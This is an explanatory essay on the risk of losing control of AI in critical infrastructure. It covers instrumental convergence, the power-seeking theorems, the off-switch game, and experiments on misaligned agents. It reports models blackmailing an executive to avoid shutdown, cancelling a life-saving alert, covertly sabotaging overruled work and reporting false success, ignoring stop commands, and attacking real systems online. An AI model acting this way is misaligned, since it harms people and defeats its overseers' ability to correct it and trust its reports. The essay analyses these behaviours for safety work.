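# How seriously AI developers should take the risk of losing control of critical systems

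## What it means to lose control of a critical system

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cut off an essential service, such as power, water, transport, health care or payments. The organisations that run these systems have automated them for decades and are now adding artificial intelligence. "Loss of control" usually refers to the worry that people may then be unable to constrain, correct or stop the AI. Researchers, regulators and journalists use the phrase for events ranging from a chatbot breaking a rule to human extinction, and some of the disagreement about how seriously to take the risk comes from these different uses.

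Suppose a water utility plans to let an AI agent set pump speeds, open and close valves and adjust the chlorine dose without anyone approving each change. At the design review, someone asks whether the agent could "take over". An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited human direction. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly established, defines agents in much the same way. The sensors and controllers that monitor and move the pumps and valves are operational technology (OT), as opposed to the office IT that handles email and billing.

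A software error in operational technology (OT) has physical results. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare a bank, where a failing AI model might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with an electric or water utility, where the power might go out or the pipes run dry. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer chances for a person to step in.

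### Three events behind one phrase

"Take over" runs together at least three different events.

An AI can err while doing the job it was assigned. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recounts investigators' finding that the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path.

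An AI can also exceed its authority (what it is allowed and able to do without a person's approval) while pursuing an assigned task. In a report for Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) cite a user who told OpenAI's agent Operator just to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions.

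Finally, an AI might escape correction altogether. In a hypothetical scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, discussed by Stix and colleagues, an AI locks human administrators out of the infrastructure behind critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

At the water works, the agent might make an error by setting the wrong chlorine dose after a sensor drifts. It would exceed its authority if it was told to cut the energy bill and switched off a low-pressure alarm that kept interrupting its pumping schedule. It would escape correction if it kept sending commands after staff had revoked its access. An engineer who assures the review that machine takeovers are science fiction has addressed only the last case.

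### The definition and its three conditions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a consensus review of the science by a large international group of experts, reserves the term "loss of control" for severe cases, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still does. Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older phrase left it unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but very difficult and expensive counted, and the new definition includes those cases.

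The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to set a much lower bar, under which people have lost control when they can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers Operator's purchase, since the user failed to direct the agent. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended such a broad definition, because the Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and it defines systemic risks as having a significant impact on the Union market. Public usage is also looser. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in November 2026 applied the term to the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

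The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions that would all have to hold before control was lost in its severe sense.

The first is capability, meaning that the system must be able to undermine human control. This would probably take some combination of long-range planning, deception, evading monitoring and copying itself to new hardware. Experts disagree about which of these abilities it would need and how much of each.

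The second is propensity, meaning how readily a model uses a harmful capability when it has the chance. Somebody might direct an AI to undermine control, out of malice or conviction, but the more common concern is misalignment, where the system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. This can happen when training teaches the wrong general lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training results would not have shown whether the agent had learned to "get the coin" or "go to that place".

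The third is an environment that gives the opportunity. The report breaks this down into the criticality of the systems the AI interacts with, its access (the channels it can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or a software interface to other systems) and its permissions to take particular actions. An AI with access to cloud infrastructure could create new computing resources or copy out the numerical weights that make up a model, while a customer service chatbot would have no opportunity to do either.

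An engineer who deploys somebody else's model has the most control over its environment. The developer has already fixed the model's capabilities and most of its propensities in training, and outsiders have trouble even measuring them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in July 2026 that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow their instructions. But the engineer at the water works can read and shorten the list of commands the agent can send. Stix and colleagues base their practical advice on deployment because an organisation can restrict permissions today, while researchers have not settled which capabilities matter or at what threshold.

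Evidence on capability also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require, but noted that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By July the UN panel was citing a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. A design that is safe only because the current model is not capable enough to misuse its access will not stay safe for long, yet equipment in this industry stays in service for decades.

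Having the most say still falls short of full control. The engineer chooses which model to use. She also writes its instructions, and can cause misalignment by choosing a bad target. "Minimise energy use", for example, is an imperfect stand-in for "supply safe water cheaply". The environment can also change after she sets it up. The condition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers access that a system can gain as well as access that it has, so a capable enough model could widen its own opportunities. Commercial pressure also works against restriction, because limiting access and permissions takes time and money.

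### Degrees of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues treat loss of control as a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then placed the 12 along two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires both preventing the AI from taking further harmful actions and halting the harmful process it has already started. The need to halt that process is easier to overlook in office software than in a water works, where cutting off the agent does not remove the excess chlorine from the pipes.

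Three degrees come out of this:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain. Operator's purchase belongs here.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, including the one with the locked-out administrators.
- Strict loss of control: harm of maximal severity that nobody can ever reverse, notably human extinction. The remaining four scenarios fall here.

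Only the bounded and strict degrees count as loss of control for Stix and colleagues. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure that they took from a 2011 United States government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. To place an event on the graph they use a logarithmic score,

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

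so that $550 trillion, roughly their figure for extinction, scores 100 and the $1.4 billion line falls at 62.

The named degrees are useful, but the numbers behind them need some care, especially when applied to a plant. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence and used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so the graph cannot show an event that is mild but hard to stop, or severe but brief. The dividing line is also high for a plant. The 2011 assessment applied its $1 billion threshold to cyberattacks on data, but its threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, as for floods and earthquakes, was $100 million. A blackout that cost $100 million would score 54 and count only as a deviation. Judged by money alone, a dosing failure that killed a dozen people in a small town would also count as a deviation. Stix and colleagues, who were writing for national policymakers,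 say that their boundaries are inexact and that better measures may exist. A plant engineer can use the same degrees but should set her own boundaries between them, measured in deaths or hours without service.

### Losing control when no machine gains it

So far "control" has meant people's control over an AI, but Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, a town wants to keep its supply of clean water, and control of the AI matters only as a means to that. People can therefore lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

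Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control needs. They must be able to set and change goals, they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the goals of the system's parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. They also need what cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback, calls requisite variety, which means enough different responses, of enough strength and speed, to match whatever happens in their surroundings. AI can damage each of these without rebelling. Operators who have relied on an agent for years may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, and then the loop fails at the deciding stage when the agent is down. An agent that raises more queries than the shift can read leaves the operators without requisite variety. Chin and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing an assembly process too complex for him to follow,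 who freezes, so the oversight predictably fails. Many arrangements with a "human in the loop" have the same weakness.

The obvious objection to this definition is that it is too broad, since it also covers a lorry driver with the sun in his eyes and a heating system in a blizzard. Chin and colleagues accept this and note that such losses have long existed. The definition therefore does little to identify a danger distinctive to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes losing control of critical systems as "passive" loss of control through over-reliance, and separates it from the active kind that it analyses. I think the definition is still hard to fault as a reminder of what engineers are protecting, because a utility could keep perfect command of its AI and still be unable to supply water without it.

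From here on, loss of control means a state in which people cannot reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. This is wider than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because a plant can suffer a disaster even if people regain control an hour later with little effort. It is narrower than the definition of Chin and colleagues, because it covers only the AI and not the plant's other problems. It does not depend on motive. The definition also needs a time limit. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence systems, proposes that people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time that the mission requires. Its example is a logistics system whose screen confirms an order to stop while a second software agent goes on redirecting shipments. Similarly, if chlorine reaches the first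 houses twenty minutes after a bad command, being able to stop the system in thirty minutes does not count as control.

An agent that exceeds its authority but stops when told to is still under human control. The discussion below uses Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control to describe the scale of the consequences.

### Who decides what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to developers and deployers. In a critical system, the deployer's role is often split between two parties, making three roles in all.

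The model developer trains the model and decides which behaviours to reward, what to test before release, and when to replace one version with the next. It has the most control over the model's capability and propensity.

The integrator builds the product that the utility buys. It picks the model, writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and decides which commands the agent can send, including any that switch off alarms.

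The plant's operator decides whether to connect the product to live equipment, which changes need a person's approval, how many staff stay trained to run the plant manually, and when to disconnect the AI. The operator also determines how critical the AI's role is, since it alone chooses whether the product controls a decorative fountain or the water main that supplies a hospital.

One company can hold several of these roles. A cloud platform that trains its own model and lets it manage its own data centres holds all three. When the roles are held by different companies, each knows different things. The developer knows what safety problems came up in training and how the model did in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this information stays undisclosed. The operator knows, for example, that valve 14 must never close while valve 9 is shut, which the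 developer has no way of learning. The integrator may know neither. If the developer then ships a new version of the model, the operator's risk assessment describes a model that is no longer running, even though the integrator's command list and the operator's procedures have not changed. Unless a contract obliges someone to tell the operator about the new version, it may not find out.

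## The arguments for and against expecting machines to resist control

Propensity is the hardest to inspect of the three conditions for a severe loss of control, because even researchers struggle to tell what goals a trained model has. Some computer scientists and philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by assuming only that a machine has a goal. They conclude that a capable machine with almost any goal would tend to keep itself running, gather resources and avoid correction. Critics have disputed every step of that reasoning.

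### The case for concern

The argument for expecting machines to resist control has four steps. People will give goals to capable systems, and training does not set those goals exactly. Holding resources and staying switched on help with most goals, so a capable system may act to do both.

The commercial reasons for the first step are plain. A water utility would pay more for an agent that finds its own ways to cut the energy bill than for one that waits to be told which pump to start. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who holds that powerful goal-directed systems will become affordable by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them. Intelligent systems would not necessarily have sensible goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that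 almost any degree of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis.

Goals go wrong in training partly because designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they reward something measurable instead. Thorstad describes an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same fault in a far more capable machine. Told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

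Goals can also misgeneralise, as the coin-collecting agent's did. Thorstad mentions another agent, trained to open chests with keys, which collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Developers may miss faults like these because large models are hard to interpret. A system also has a reason to hide a goal that its developers would want to correct.

The third step is called instrumental convergence. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves. Bostrom generalised the idea, arguing that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same means are useful for many goals. This doesn't require a survival instinct. In Russell's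 example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off.

Suppose technicians at the water works disconnect the agent for maintenance every Tuesday night, when electricity is cheapest and the agent would otherwise be filling the reservoirs. Each disconnection raises the energy bill, so an agent able to predict this could lower the bill by keeping its connection open. Whether it would do so depends on its other goals and its permissions, and the fourth step is weakest on this point. Usefulness is also a less precise idea than it seems. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Raising the chance of success is only one possible account.

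### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this reasoning mathematically. They study a simplified world called a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward. The "power" of a state is, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible ways of assigning rewards to states. An agent with more power can achieve a wider range of goals.

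A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, pumping from reservoir A, or pumping from reservoir B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Accepting shutdown is the best policy in the two arrangements where "switched off" gets the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. If there were nine ways to stay on instead of two, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the arrangements.

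Turner and colleagues prove a general version, which applies to a choice between two separate sets of lasting outcomes where the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller. For any assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the larger set as the smaller. Shutdown is often a single state with no way out, so fewer rearrangements tend to favour it. In Pac-Man, most assignments of rewards make it optimal to avoid immediate death, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

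The proof assumes an optimal agent in a finite world that it can observe fully. Real controllers observe the plant through imperfect sensors and are rarely optimal. The word "most" in the result also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers anybody else.

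In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality and extended the result to a wide range of decision procedures that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the theory predicts power-seeking from trained policies insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. An agent that learned a different goal in training, or a loose set of habits, may not meet that condition.

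### The off-switch game

The theorem treats the reward as settled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that has the job of benefiting a person but is unsure what would benefit her. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person's off switch, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

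Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's. Rob, a software assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that she refuses and the outcome is worth 0. Asking is worth

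0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The gain of 8 equals the expected loss that Alice's refusal prevents, a 40 percent chance of an average loss of 20. Rob gains less from asking when it is more confident. If it believes the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If it is certain the value is 40, asking gains nothing.

So far Alice has always answered correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, asking is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. They also consider people who make mistakes. For instance, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the child an off switch. The last column of the table extends Neth's figures to this case, giving the share of answers that would have to be reversed, through Alice's error or a bad connection,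 for asking to lose its advantage.

| What Rob believes the booking is worth | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking | Reversed answers that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | about 1.2% |
| exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | no gain to cancel |

In the middle row, a machine that is 90 percent sure of its plan does better by ignoring the operator if it expects more than about one in 80 of the operator's answers to be wrong. Tired operators on a night shift might well be wrong more often than that, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human override. In the bottom row, any operator error makes asking the worse choice.

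Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, but that making it too unsure of itself will make it ineffective. They also find that the loss of value grows sharper as the robot has more actions to choose from. In their model, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out what the person wants, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a solution for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human irrationality.

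Neth adds two reasons why a machine might not defer. It might put no value on learning, for example because its designers made it especially averse to bad outcomes and so it avoids evidence that could mislead it. Or it might value learning but treat the person's answer as an unreliable guide to what she prefers. He also notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected benefit. The game is therefore better read as a design target than as a description of products on sale. An agent whose only goal is to minimise energy use is close to the bottom row of the table, because it has no uncertainty about its goal for an operator to resolve.

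### Overpopulation on Mars

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the best-known objection in 2015. He said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was disputing the first step of the case, that sufficiently capable systems are coming soon enough to matter. On this view, engineers cannot design safeguards for a machine whose workings nobody can foresee, and trying takes time away from fixing faults in existing systems. Ng was still a sceptic in 2024, when he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Thorstad describes as aimed largely at hypothesised existential risks. By then he argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology.

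Russell replied that humanity was already investing heavily in the journey, so a better comparison would be moving everyone to Mars without planning what they would breathe. Developments in the decade since then have supported his view. Companies now sell agents that choose their own actions, and these agents can handle increasingly long tasks. Ng's objection keeps some force against the most extreme scenarios, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. But Ng's objection offers little reassurance to a utility that is about to connect an agent to its pumps, and his preference for judging applications would lead the utility to examine that connection.

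### Goals as design choices

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research when Ng made his remark, objects to a different part of the case. He argues that humans want to survive and dominate because they evolved to, and that machines have no such history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with him for the claim that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. LeCun has since proposed systems that must satisfy guardrail objectives every time they plan an action. If he is right, engineers will choose an AI's goals and limits much as they choose the governor on a turbine, and will improve both through experience.

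Thorstad offers some support for this from language models. Russell's cancer machine goes wrong because it takes a crude instruction literally, and a system that has learned from a wide range of human writing need not. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that errors like collecting keys instead of opening chests become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments.

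The coffee example answers the part of the objection about instincts, since the robot avoids shutdown only so that it can get the coffee. Turner and colleagues also derive the tendency from the structure of the environment, without assuming a human-like motive. The part about guardrails is harder to dismiss. Omohundro himself wrote that the drives would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he and LeCun disagree mainly about how hard it will be to counteract them.

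An integrator who buys a finished language model did not choose its objectives, and a prohibition in its written instructions is much weaker than one built into the way it plans. A model that can explain why an action is wrong may still take that action. Operator, for example, made its purchase despite its training. Experiments that give models the chance to overstep are better evidence of how they will behave than asking them what they would do.

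### From useful to likely

Thorstad mainly criticizes the move from the third step to the fourth. Bostrom's thesis claims that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. The first claim can be true without the second. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts that machines will disempower humanity must show that the machines would seek power to a catastrophic degree and would accept the consequences for everyone else.

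He thinks the theorem does not help, because counting rearrangements of rewards is little evidence of which rewards an agent actually has. If someone values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her, it is not just luck that the two values were not swapped. Giving that person the further options of blackmail and murder increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, but does not make that person more likely to commit a crime.

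Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most sets of rewards favour entering it, which would give developers an easy way to retire a dangerous machine. Defenders of the argument could reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same. But they would then no longer be relying on the number of states, so they could not infer that agents will avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

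These are good arguments against treating the theorem as a forecast. Turner and colleagues partly answer them by arguing that well-meaning designers may still find it hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. More importantly for a plant, Thorstad sets out to refute a much stronger claim than an engineer needs. He accepts that some mis-specified goals may arise and escape detection, and that people pursue money and power in moderation. An agent that mildly prefers to keep its connection open on Tuesday nights could still injure a technician who believes the pumps are isolated.

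His reassurance about language models also does not cover controllers that learn from a hand-written numerical reward, such as energy used per cubic metre pumped, which engineers may well use. Thorstad agrees that such rewards can go dramatically wrong when designers have to formalise and hard-code them. Such a controller has no knowledge of morality to draw on. It is also usually too narrow to plan an escape, so its failures are likely to be local, like the bucket over the head.

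### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a machine gains power just by being intelligent. "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay, compares AI to electricity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They argue that control depends on how organisations deploy a system. An AI can open valves only if somebody connects it to them, and engineers already know how to restrict access, monitor behaviour and build in fail-safes. If a system took instructions too literally, people would also notice in minor jobs long before they trusted it with major ones. These points challenge the last step of the case for expecting resistance, because the machine may never be in a position to act on its incentives.

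*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the pace of AI's economic effects from the danger of misuse, which readers often conflate. It argues that AI changes the economy slowly because firms must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and they name power grids among the systems that are under-defended today.

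*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, disputes the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also argues that gradual effects would not show AI to be a normal technology, because the effects may be gradual only at first. This is a fair warning about extrapolation, but the reply does not identify a point at which deployment controls would stop working.

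The argument also has two more specific weaknesses. First, building trust through minor jobs works only if the system behaves the same way in major ones, and misgeneralised goals look right until the surroundings change. Second, a plant's deployment decisions cover only its own agents. Hugging Face had not deployed the OpenAI agents that broke into it. Like Kapoor and Narayanan's attacker, an agent that exceeds its authority elsewhere doesn't need anyone at the target to adopt it, and resilience would help against both.

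Even so, this objection is the most useful one to an engineer. The case for concern describes incentives, and a machine's incentive to keep a valve open has no effect if a separate mechanism closes it. Careful deployment is enough if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and even if they are wrong about more capable systems, it is still the part of the problem the utility can work on now.

### Which failures to look for

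The engineer at the water works can use argument alone to work out which failures to look for. For each target she gives the agent, she can ask what would improve the score without improving the water supply. The third step of the case suggests that the agent might keep credentials after a job ends, request wider permissions than the job needs, delay a stop command, or silence an alarm that interrupts the work. The off-switch game suggests a less obvious behaviour. A confident agent that must seek approval can gain by presenting its proposals so that the operator is unlikely to refuse, which makes the approval step worthless even though it remains in place.

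The same reasoning suggests that the energy target should not count the hours when technicians have disconnected the agent. Counting them gives the agent a reason to avoid disconnection, and excluding them weakens that reason. It also suggests making overrides more reliable, because a machine that learns from its operators has grounds to discount unreliable ones. The engineer can justify both precautions without deciding whether machines will ever threaten humanity.

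These arguments do not give an engineer a failure rate. Four of the six arrangements of rewards favour staying on, but that does not give a product a two-thirds chance of resisting shutdown, because developers do not choose rewards at random. The 1.2 percent in the table depends on a belief that Russell and Neth made up as an illustration. Bostrom could be right that a wide range of goals favours self-preservation even if a particular model, trained in a particular way, almost never acts on it. An engineer who has only these arguments should list "agent ignores stop command" as a hazard and leave its frequency blank.

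## Experiments on whether models overstep their instructions

Engineers can use experiments to estimate how often a hazard such as "agent ignores stop command" will occur. Researchers give a model a job, some tools and an opportunity to exceed its authority, then repeat the situation many times and count how often it does so. The resulting percentage applies to one model in one situation, and most of the debate about these experiments is over how far it generalizes to other models and situations.

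### Blackmail and a cancelled alarm

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, reports the best-known experiments of this kind. Researchers placed 16 models from several developers inside fictional companies. In the main scenario, the model handled a company's email and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent.

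Another scenario in the study is closer to a critical system. The executive is stuck in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him, and an automatic alert goes out to the emergency services. The company lets the model cancel alerts so that it can deal with false alarms. Most of the models cancelled this genuine alert in at least some runs.

Anthropic's researchers called the alert scenario extremely contrived, and that is also the strongest objection to the whole study. A handful of emails gave the model a motive, a secret and a means, and it had few other ways to reach its goal. But the artificial setting may also have made some models behave better. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

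Later Claude models do far better, with perfect scores on the agentic misalignment tests from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards, according to the Jerusalem Post. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains both the original failure and the improvement. Anthropic had trained the Claude 4 models to behave well almost entirely through chat, with no practice at using tools. When put in charge of an email account, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs tend to act in fiction. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

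A perfect score on a test doesn't show that a model will behave well elsewhere, because the developer may have trained it on similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs across three scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations cut the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

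Training on conversations in which a human user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice worked as well as the best training on scenarios that resembled the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader set of tests. An integrator who compares two products by their scores on a published test cannot tell whether either has learned to behave well or only to pass that test.

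### New scenarios in 2026

One remedy is to write scenarios that no model has seen. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers this way in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company, and the project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment. They ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and had another model classify the transcripts.

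Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one case it neutralised the experiment and reported a routine success, then admitted the change when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, but all of them sometimes blocked or altered the work without authority and told the team about it. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered openly in this way in two runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13. Open interference is easier to manage because somebody can reverse it, but an agent on a water network that openly refuses to open a valve may still leave a district without water.

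Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted this scenario by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody has found a version in which it fails. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By the formula Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, 11 covert cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 percent.

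A second scenario shows why developers should not maximise obedience. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and hiding a payment to himself. In one run it sent 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later removed the payment from the records at the founder's request. In another run it recognised the fraud, told the lawyer, and went on to warn investors after the founder had told it to stop taking actions. Many people would sympathise with the model's behaviour in the second run, even though it ignored a stop command.

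### Starting a sabotage and continuing one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run the most varied set of experiments outside the companies. It began with the concern that models could undermine the safety research that AI developers increasingly use them to do. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) gave four models research tasks inside a simulated AI company, varying the purpose of the research, whether the model worked alone, and whether the work could lead to its replacement. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help.

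*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues (AISI, April 2026), tested four Claude models in two ways. The unprompted test gave a model ordinary research work with opportunities for sabotage. The continuation test started the model partway through such work, with a record of its earlier reasoning and actions already heading towards sabotage.

Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the four, behaved well in the unprompted test. In the continuation test, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and usually disguised this. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) consider the continuation result more troubling. They argue that a user could trigger the same behaviour by accidentally giving the model material that contained a sabotage narrative.

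The continuation test measures whether a model recovers from a bad start. It cannot show that Mythos Preview would ever get into that position by itself, because the researchers wrote the incriminating record. Recovery matters in practice for an agent that runs for weeks and reads its own log at the start of each session, since it could form a plan based on one corrupted entry.

### A test on the live internet

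AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated company networks. AISI had given the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total, across 10 of the 122 runs (about 8 percent).

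In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its test environment. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

The rate varied widely between models around the average of 8 percent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Treating the 122 runs as separate trials would therefore make the result seem more certain than it is.

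The instructions were also unclear. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI accepts that both problems probably contributed, but it saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. It cannot say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. It concludes only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and that its frequency elsewhere is unknown.

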